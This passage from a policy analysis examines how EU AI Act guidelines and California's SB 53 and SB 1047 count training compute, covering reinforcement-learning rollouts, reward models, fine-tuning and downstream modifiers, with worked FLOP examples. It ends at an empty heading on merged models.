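Safety training counts under both tests because it updates parameters. Erben and colleagues considered an exemption for it but advised against one. They argue that people often can't separate techniques that make a model safer from those that make it more capable, and that safety techniques can themselves add capabilities. For example, training a model to follow instructions can make it better at refusing some requests and more useful for everything else. An exemption would also reward developers for describing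 ordinary fine-tuning as safety work.

Counting safety training could discourage a developer from doing it, but only if the developer is just below a threshold. This is because the safety fine-tuning in the example adds 0.25% to the compute of pre-training.

### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, each layer of a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them during the backward pass. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole forward pass, and training takes about 8PD operations instead of 6PD, an increase of a third.

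The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude the repeated operations. The Forum reasons that these operations replace stored information and don't make the model more capable. This exclusion is the most convincing one, because without it, two developers could train identical models on identical data and the one whose chips had less memory would report the higher total.

The narrow test reaches the same result less directly. Recomputed activations are inputs to a parameter update and depend on the model's current state, so the answer to the second question is literally yes. But Erben and colleagues recommend the 6PD formula, which includes only one forward pass. The three state laws have no exclusion for recomputation, so a strict reader could argue that it is part of the computing for the training run. A developer using full recomputation would then reach 10^26 operations when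 the 6PD total is only 7.5 × 10^25.

### Computation after release

Neither test counts inference, the computation a model uses to answer users. One reason to exclude it is that adding it all up would measure how much people use a model. The hypothetical model uses 10^26 FLOP in its first 100 days of answering users, but its weights don't change in that time. Erben and colleagues give a weaker reason, which is that downstream companies adopt the methods that improve answers at this stage, while the thresholds are aimed at model developers. This is only partly true, because many developers sell access to their own models and decide how long those models may reason. If a developer trains a model further on its own outputs, as with rollouts, Erben and colleagues would count the computation that generated them.

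Critics of training-only counts are more concerned about the compute a model can use on a single task. Ansari observes that the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging approach all attach no obligations to inference. He cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. Three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. The wide test can cover much of this because it includes the earlier training of reused weights. The fourth is using more inference compute, which neither test counts because it adds no training compute.

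Epoch AI and its co-authors add that the same amount of training compute can have very different effects. They compare GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o additional reasoning training. That training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet o1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. Access to tools such as web search and coding software improves results further without any training. Both EU tests give every operation the same weight, so neither reflects these differences.

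All the proposed remedies are less simple than a single training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. A developer could still apply this before release. But most new language models may soon have had such training, and the lower threshold would then replace the higher one. The paper also notes that the danger is limited because many current methods stop improving results after a point, so a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute.

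*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, two models would get the same score if one used a hundredth of the other's training compute and a hundred times its inference compute. The score therefore reflects the trade-off between training and inference that worries critics. However, regulators would have to choose the weights, and a developer often can't know before release how much inference its customers will pay for.

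Another option is to count all compute used in development and deployment. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track when a model's inference compute exceeds its training compute by a set amount. It concedes that this would be more intrusive than counting only training compute, because someone would have to find out what customers were using the compute for.

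The EU already has a partial alternative, because the Commission can designate models below 10^25. Erben and colleagues cite this power in reply to Sara Hooker's earlier criticism of compute thresholds. The Commission could use it to cover a small model that becomes dangerous with enough inference, provided it notices the model.

The Commission is currently under more pressure to change the threshold than the counting rule. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would leave the Commission with fewer models to supervise. It would also exempt more of the models that rely on inference for their capabilities, and the Commission would have to find those by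 other means.

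## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Until about 2024, post-training used so little compute that a developer counting only pre-training reached almost the same total as one counting every stage. This is no longer true for some models. The change is harder to estimate for the largest models, because their developers seldom publish how much compute each stage used.

### When post-training was about 1%

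Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, fits the older pattern, in which fine-tuning took a small share of training compute. Training on one example of about 1,000 tokens took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11 parameters) × (1,000 tokens), or about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. Meta reported about 9,000 fine-tuning steps, and Erben and colleagues guessed from the pre-training setup that each step used 16,000 examples. If so, fine-tuning took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for pre-training. The guess could be far off, but even with five times as many examples, counting only pre-training would have missed less than 5% of the total.

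Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that developers made progress mainly by increasing pre-training compute, which grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

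Around September 2024, developers began to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and found ways to use much more reinforcement learning effectively. Epoch AI estimates that after this change, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Post-training used a hundredth as much compute, so tripling it took far less additional compute.

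### DeepSeek-R1 and the 20% figure

Erben and colleagues took their figure of roughly 20% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 from an outside estimate, and DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest the estimate was much too high.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that the main reinforcement-learning phase took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training the base model, DeepSeek V3. It was written before DeepSeek had published a cost for R1. DeepSeek's charts showed about 8,000 reinforcement-learning steps and answers averaging 4,000 tokens, but not the number of answers per step. Epoch AI used the figures from earlier DeepSeek work, 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, which gives a total of about 2 trillion tokens. It named this assumed batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty.

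Later in 2025, DeepSeek said that training R1 cost $294,000, the first such figure from the company, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. This was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. An unofficial technical summary, *DeepSeek R1*, lists the GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) used: 101,000 for a preliminary model called R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* reports that the base model, V3, took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, so post-training used about 5% as much chip time.

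The difference in units can't explain the gap between the two figures. Epoch AI assumed a chip that performs 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, 101,000 GPU-hours could deliver at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the 6.1 × 10^23 that Epoch AI estimated for the same phase, and real training runs operate well below peak speed. If the chips ran at 23% of peak, as Epoch AI estimates they did in pre-training, all 147,000 GPU-hours would come to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or between 5% and 6% of pre-training compute.

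Some counting rules may include even less, because more than two thirds of the GPU-hours went to R1-Zero, whose weights are not in R1. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to help write examples, then started again from V3 and fine-tuned it. A rule that counts only the computation behind the final model's weights would include at most 46,000 GPU-hours of post-training, under 2% of the GPU-hours used for V3. So although R1 is good evidence that a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot, it is poor evidence that post-training had become a large part of total training compute by early 2025.

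### GPT-5 and the larger developers

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the GPT series. Epoch AI explains this with hypothetical figures. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, new post-training methods could match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

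In this example, post-training's share rises from 1% to 9% even though OpenAI spends no more on it. But the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, by almost the same proportion as pre-training alone. Counting post-training makes the total accurate but doesn't restore the old relation between compute and capability.

OpenAI could in principle have kept training GPT-5 until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release a model. Epoch AI inferred all of this from outside OpenAI. Its cost estimates are rough, and it derived the tenfold reduction in pre-training compute from limited data and says the figure varies between benchmarks.

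Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement-learning compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, so Epoch AI did not expect the rate to last much more than a year. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training.

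### Two disclosures from Cursor

The clearest developer statements about post-training compute come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for its previous model, on the same pre-trained base, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training that base.

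Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, attributes 85% of that model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Counting only Moonshot's training would therefore miss most of the total. The "additional training" presumably includes continued pre-training, which Cursor also did for the preceding model, Composer 2.

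Cursor doesn't give a FLOP figure for either model, or say whether it measured compute in operations, chip time or money. The choice of measure can change the share considerably. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses less of their capacity. If Cursor's 85% is a share of chip time, all of it spent on reinforcement learning, and chips run at 10% of peak there and 25% in pre-training, then reinforcement learning accounts for 8.5 / (8.5 + 3.75), or 69%, of operations. With chips at 5% of peak in reinforcement learning and 35% in pre-training, the share drops to 45%.

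Company budgets don't help much either, because they don't show how much of the spending on reinforcement learning went into a released model and how much into experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including both pre-training and post-training, made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, which seems right. Legislators can no longer assume that post-training compute is negligible, because Cursor's figures show that it can exceed pre-training compute. But Cursor started from a finished model and put its whole effort into one kind of task, which is unusual. Its figures don't show that the same is true at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

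### What happens in a reinforcement-learning step

DeepSeek's method for R1, group relative policy optimisation, makes it easy to see where the computation goes. Epoch AI describes a loop that repeats thousands of times:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch. These are the rollouts.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a score.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the same question and adjusts the weights, so that answers with above-average scores become more likely.

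Suppose the model writes 64 answers to a maths problem and 16 are correct. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 64 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the developer has spent compute on 64 answers that it can't use for an update.

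Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it about 6. The ratio of generation to updates is therefore

2 × P × (tokens generated) / (6 × P × (tokens trained on)).

If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation takes a third as much compute as the updates. If it trains on less than a third of those tokens, generation takes more compute than the updates. Training several times on the same rollouts increases the updates' share of the compute.

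The 2PD formula can also underestimate the compute used for rollouts. Once an answer from DeepSeek V3 reaches a few thousand tokens, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do, so Epoch AI counted 4 operations per parameter per token for generation instead of 2. A developer that applied 2PD to such a model would report about half the compute its rollouts used.

The developer of the hypothetical model trains on a quarter of what the model writes. Generating 20 trillion tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and updating on 5 trillion takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25. With 6 × 10^25 of pre-training, the total is

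- 6 × 10^25 FLOP if only pre-training counts
- 7.5 × 10^25 with the updates
- 9.5 × 10^25 with the rollouts as well.

All three counts are above the EU's threshold and below the American one, so the choice among them doesn't yet change which thresholds the model crosses. But the full count is only 5 × 10^24 below the American threshold, and generating another 5 trillion tokens would close that gap. If the developer used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the full count would be 1.2 × 10^26, while a count of pre-training alone would still be 6 × 10^25.

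### Scoring the answers

Scoring can take almost no computation or a great deal. A program that checks a maths answer or tests a piece of code needs very little. Scoring answers to open-ended questions usually requires a reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and that model has to process every answer.

If a reward model with 50 billion parameters reads all 20 trillion tokens in the example, it uses 2 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This raises the total to 9.7 × 10^25, still under 10^26. A reward model with more than 125 billion active parameters would push the total over 10^26. That size is plausible because developers often want a capable grader.

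### Which parts the laws cover

The table applies the American sentence and the two EU measures to each part of the example. It adds a value function, a second network that some methods train alongside the model to predict the score an unfinished answer will get. The figures assume a reward model with 50 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens, and a value function as large as the model itself.

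| Computation | FLOP | SB 53 (10^26) | EU wide measure (10^25) | EU narrow measure (10^23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10^25 | Included | Included | Unclear |
| Scoring with the reward model | 2 × 10^24 | Probably included | Included | Unclear |
| Updating the model | 1.5 × 10^25 | Included | Included | Included |
| Training the reward model | 3 × 10^20 | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded by implication |
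| Training the value function | 1.5 × 10^25 | Probably included | Excluded | Excluded by implication |

SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which covers rollouts and probably scoring. A developer could object that the sentence ends with "other material modifications" and that only the updates modify the model. But that reading would exclude more than half of the process the legislature named.

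A developer could argue for a lower total by splitting one loop into two stages. Suppose the model writes 20 trillion tokens, and the developer stores them, picks the best 5 trillion and fine-tunes on those. The compute is the same as before, 2 × 10^25 for writing and 1.5 × 10^25 for training. But the writing now looks like generating synthetic data, which SB 53 probably leaves out when a separate model does it. It is less clear whether SB 53 leaves it out when a model writes its own data. If it does, the total is 7.5 × 10^25 instead of 9.5 × 10^25. A court might well reject this argument if the developer alternated the stages every few hours, but less readily if it ran each stage once.

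Under the EU's broad measure, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate both rollouts and private synthetic data, so discarded answers count whether the provider calls them failed rollouts or rejected data.

Under the narrow measure, whether rollouts count depends on what it means to contribute "directly" to parameter updates. An ordinary reading might include only the passes through the network that produce an update. Erben and colleagues used the phrase more broadly, concluding that the search in AlphaGo Zero contributes directly because the network is trained on its results. Rollouts would also count in that sense, but the Commission has never said that it uses the phrase this way. The question matters only for models close to 10^23 FLOP, which seldom get trillions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

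### Reward models and value functions

The Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models, including reward models and value functions, covers only the compute used to train them. Under the general rule, a provider must still count the compute used to run a reward model to score answers.

Little is lost by excluding the computation used to train reward models. According to *DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and another on 106,000 labelled examples. Even if both models were as large as R1 and every answer ran to 1,000 tokens, a single pass through the data would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of V3's pre-training. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, and counting that model's pre-training would add a huge amount of computation that has very little influence on the main model. Erben and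 colleagues point out that nobody knows how to convert an auxiliary model's training compute into a contribution to the main model.

A value function, by contrast, can be as large as the model and train on the same answers, so updating it can take as much computation as updating the model. In the example, these updates would add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Older methods rely on a value function, but DeepSeek's method instead compares each answer with the others to the same question.

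Excluding value functions is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both networks in a similar case, generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, because each improves only if the other does. A value function has the same relation to the model it helps to train. Unusually, the narrow test would probably count more computation here than the wide one.

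The Commission adds that its exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this conflicts with its instruction to count every parameter update. AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner, so training the value function and training the model were the same operations. The Commission can't have meant to exempt those. It was probably thinking of a model that grades its own answers, but it would help if the Commission clarified this in a revision of the guidelines.

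### What an updates-only count missed in AlphaGo Zero

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran a search that used its network repeatedly and found a better move than the network chose on its own. Training then adjusted the network to choose the better move without searching. The improved network made later searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

Erben and colleagues estimate that search used 540 times as much compute as training. If a developer used the same method with a total of 10^25 FLOP, counting only the updates would give less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

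The thresholds would not have applied to AlphaGo Zero, because it could only play Go. Reinforcement learning for language models also currently has a far lower ratio of generation compute to training compute, at least where developers train on much of the model's output. At the usual 2 operations per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on, a developer would have to generate about 1,600 tokens for every one it trains on to reach AlphaGo Zero's ratio of 540 to 1.

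But the ratio rises quickly on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the developer trains only on the successes. For every token kept, generation takes 2,000 operations per parameter and the update takes 6, a ratio of more than 300. Developers have reason to train on problems that their models can barely solve, because a model learns little from those it always gets right. A rule that counts only updates would exclude most of the computation in these cases, and would give developers an incentive to generate more and select more strictly.

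### Tülu and cheap changes

Some post-training changes a model noticeably but uses too little compute to affect any total. Erben and colleagues analyze one example, Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

AllenAI used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no reward model during training. The model being trained and several others answered a set of prompts, and a strong model such as GPT-4o graded the answers. AllenAI then paired useful answers with less useful ones and trained the model to favour the more useful answer in each pair. The method also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer before this training began, to keep the training from changing the model too much.

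Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and the check against the starting model takes another 2. For about 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the total is 8 × (1.5 × 10^8) × (4.05 × 10^11), or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Llama's pre-training took about 80,000 times as much. The fine-tuning total excludes the computation used to write and grade the answers, which the narrow test treats as reusable data.

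Erben and colleagues report that the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2 after this step, a gain they call marginal. But they warn that such methods can improve particular abilities much more than an average suggests, and that those abilities may be the ones that matter for systemic risk. They also cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a standard set of maths problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on well-chosen synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the model's original training.

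One proposal would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about one because of its risks. Asking makes sense, but adding a technique's 5 × 10^20 FLOP to Llama's total would change it by only about 0.001%. The regulator would learn something from a description of the technique, but would have to test the model to find out what effect the technique had.

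## Checkpoints, merged models and later developers

AllenAI's preference training added about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to a model that Meta had already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. AllenAI's model is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk if Meta's computation is included, and far below it otherwise. A regulator also has to decide whether AllenAI, which did so little of the computation, should have the duties that come with the total. Similar problems arise when a company releases successive versions of a model or merges several models into one.

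### Where a model begins and ends

The European Commission's guidelines interpret "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model or has others do on its behalf.

According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), under the consultation draft a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could create a new model. In the final version, only another company's modifications can do that.

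A provider therefore updates one set of documentation instead of starting again with each version, and assesses systemic risk continuously. The change may also affect deadlines, because the Commission says the extension to August 2027 for models released before August 2025 covers them throughout their lifecycle. A provider that releases a new version in late 2026 thus has a reason to describe it as a later stage of a model from early 2025, since a new model would have to comply at once. The guidelines don't settle what happens if the provider starts a second large pre-training run from the old model's weights, which is a further development of the old model but also looks like the start of a new one.

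The answer doesn't affect the 10^25 count, because a provider must include the earlier training of any weights it started from, even if that training took place before the lifecycle began.

### Versions in series and versions in parallel

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model later trains a new version from its saved weights, using another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for parameter updates. Counting only updates, the first version took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The new version passes the American threshold if the developer adds the two runs together, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, but not if it counts each run separately.

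SB 53 seems to require adding the compute for an update to that of the original training run, because its sentence on what to count covers both the original run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". It probably also counts rollouts, which bring the first version to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, so an update of just over 5 × 10^24 would take the total past the 10^26 threshold.

If the developer adds the 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three steps of 10^25, each starting from the previous version, the third version still passes the threshold. If the developer instead uses the three steps to make three variants of the same checkpoint, one each for conversation, coding and science, each variant has 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of updates behind it. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation that trained that model, so on this count all three stay below the threshold.

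The EU position is less clear. Since all later work by the provider belongs to one model's lifecycle, a literal reader could treat the three variants as a single model and add up their computation. This makes no difference for a model that has already passed 10^25 FLOP, but it could for a model a tenth of the size, where each variant has 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the sum is 1.05 × 10^25. Counting the variants separately seems right, because the Commission's general rule is to count computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training the coding variant did not contribute to those of the conversational one.

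### Who counts as a developer in California

Under SB 53's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer must have trained or started to train a frontier model, and must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold.

Some summaries omit the second condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes frontier developers as entities that trained, or started to train, high-compute models, and the compliance guide in JD Supra's *California SB 53* describes them similarly. A small firm that relied on either could easily misclassify itself. If it spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result is a frontier model and the firm did some of the training. But the firm is not a frontier developer under the full definition, because it used only a tiny fraction of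 the computing power.

The original developer keeps its duties for the model it trained, and JD Supra's guide says that these continue even if its later compute use drops below the threshold. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. But if an outside firm releases a modified version, nobody seems to owe a report on it, because the original developer didn't release it and the outside firm isn't a frontier developer.

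This result is sensible for light fine-tuning but harder to defend when the second firm does a lot of training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another takes the weights and adds 3 × 10^25. The model has now been trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has exceeded the threshold of 10^26. In principle, each could use almost 10^26 operations, producing a model trained with nearly twice the threshold amount, without either becoming a frontier developer.

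A regulator could try to close this gap by reading the definitions together. The developer definition refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include computing for the original training run, so the second company's total would include the first company's computing. But the definition's words are "the person has used". People don't ordinarily say that a company used the computers on which someone else trained a model years earlier, so the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail.

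The two companies could even belong to the same group. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue for its $500 million test but has no similar rule for their computing power. The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably have covered two subsidiaries that planned the split. SB 53's definitions don't mention such groups. A court might still look past an arrangement that existed only to avoid the law, but it would find little support in the definitions.

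California's approach is easier to apply because a firm only has to know its own compute. Many firms that fine-tune a model don't know how much compute went into it, so they would struggle to follow a rule that added the original developer's compute to everyone else's. The open-source community would probably object to such a rule, and the Department of Technology must consider that community's input when recommending changes to the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

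### The EU's one-third criterion

In the EU, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission compares this with ordinary product rules, under which a thoroughly overhauled product may count as new.

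The criterion is relative so that it treats large and small models alike. If the modifier updates all P parameters, the condition is

6 × P × (new tokens) > (1/3) × 6 × P × (original tokens).

The number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens, with no other training, that is about 6.7 trillion. A modifier that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones could train on almost 10 trillion tokens before reaching the same compute. As Erben and colleagues point out, a frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the computer doesn't have to work out a correction for it.

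A modifier that becomes a provider has documentation duties only for the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification of this size will change the risk.

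The Commission offers no measurements to support its one-third criterion, and some important modifications take far less compute. OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. An outside company that did the same would have stayed far below the criterion. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly. But most companies will presumably check only the compute ratio.

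In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion, and called it primarily forward-looking. Cursor's Composer 2.5 now seems to meet it. The threshold, a third of the original model's compute, equals a quarter of the original and modification compute combined. Cursor's share of that combined total is 85%, or 45% using the lowest conversion from chip time to operations given earlier.

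Several situations remain unclear:

- A customer may fine-tune a model through the provider's online interface without ever holding the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and says control over the weights may be an important factor. If the answer is the provider, the one-third criterion doesn't apply.
- One company may add 30% of the original compute, and a second company another 30% to the result. Neither passes a third, but together they have added 60%. The guidelines don't explain whether "the original model" means the first company's starting point or the second's.
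- The original may be just below the systemic-risk threshold. If it took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the modifier has stayed under a third and the original provider's own model is still below 10^25.

The last of these is a smaller version of California's gap. It affects only original models above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because adding a third to anything smaller doesn't reach 10^25. A single modifier can exceed the threshold by at most a third before becoming a provider, whereas in California the total can reach almost twice the threshold. If the modifier in the example added 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would become a provider. Its model would then count as having 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, because the wide measure includes the training of reused weights.

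All this comes from the July 2025 version of the guidelines. Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on the same subject. That date could be a mistake for 2025 or refer to a revision.

### When the modifier doesn't know the original total

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a threshold in its place. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

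A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model usually faces a stricter test. If the original took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a modifier that knows this and eleven times lower for one that doesn't. The exception is a model that the Commission designated as posing systemic risk although it took less than 10^25 FLOP. If that model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP for a modifier that knows this and five times higher for one that doesn't.

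So anyone who modifies a large model has a good reason to look for an estimate of its training compute, and to prefer a high one. Finding one is often easy for an openly released model, because the parameter count is public and the developer may have published the number of training tokens. These give an estimate of the compute used for pre-training, but not for rollouts or discarded synthetic data, which only the original developer can know. The Commission may have the full figure, since a provider that passes 10^25 must report its estimate to two significant figures, but it must also protect trade secrets.

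A modifier would be wise to keep a record of its compute calculation, because the EU's AI Office has begun sending providers formal requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How a wider count lets modifiers off

The counting rule affects the one-third criterion in a way that is easy to miss. Including more computation in the original model's total makes it more likely that the original developer has duties, but also raises the bar for anyone who modifies the model. For the hypothetical model, the bar depends on the count as follows:

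| What counts in the original | Original total (FLOP) | One third | Does a modification of 3 × 10^25 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also reinforcement-learning updates | 7.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also rollouts | 9.5 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Also private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | No |

The original model poses systemic risk under EU law, so the Commission's wide measure applies and the last row is the relevant one. A company that modifies the model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore does not become a provider, although the same modification would have made it one if the Commission had counted only updates.

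The wide measure should apply to the modification too, which can reverse the result. If the 3 × 10^25 all went to updates and the modifier used another 10^25 to generate rollouts, its total is 4 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. In the example, the wide measure increases the original total by a factor of 1.47, so it is more lenient than the narrow measure for modifiers whose own totals grow by less than that, namely companies that do plain fine-tuning on existing data. It is stricter for a company that generates a lot of data and trains on little of it, which seems reasonable if the generation is what improves the model.

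Still, a company that fine-tunes on existing data can't control how many rollouts the original developer generated, so it is odd that its duties should depend on that number. The Commission could avoid this by using the narrow measure for both the original model and the modification. This would also make the original model's compute easier for modifiers to estimate.

### SB 1047's fixed threshold

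California's legislators tried both a relative and a fixed test for fine-tuning in 2024. A June draft of SB 1047, quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, no longer treated a model as a derivative of the original if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original's compute. Thezvi wanted the bill to clarify that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pre-training.

Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) set out the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead. Anyone who reached it by fine-tuning a covered model would become the developer of a new covered model. The committee defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data, which is broad enough to include continued pre-training. The final bill applied this rule only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.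 That condition would rarely have mattered at first, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's estimated price.

With a fixed threshold, the modifier doesn't need to know the original model's exact total, only whether it was a covered model, which under SB 1047 meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The threshold also stays the same if a regulator changes how the original's compute is counted. If the original had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and met the cost condition, a modification of 3 × 10^25 would have just reached SB 1047's threshold, but it falls below the EU's, which is 3.7 × 10^25 for that model.

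The disadvantage of a fixed threshold is that it becomes a smaller share of the original model's training compute as models grow. For an original of 10^27 operations, the EU threshold is 3.3 × 10^26 and the June draft's would have been 2.5 × 10^26, but the fixed threshold is 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original. A developer modifying a model with 500 billion parameters reaches 3 × 10^25 operations after training on 10 trillion tokens, or after 1 trillion tokens if the model has 5 trillion parameters. Legislators seem to have expected this problem, since SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold from 2027.

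They also handled modifications below the threshold better than SB 53 does. A model modified in this way was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety protocol had to consider the risks of such derivatives. But the final wording appears to contain a mistake. It repeats the cost condition in the definition of a derivative, so on a literal reading a lightly fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Cheaper fine-tuning, by far the most common kind, would have produced a model that was arguably neither a covered model nor a derivative. The committee's June version had no such condition.

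### Averaged checkpoints and merged models

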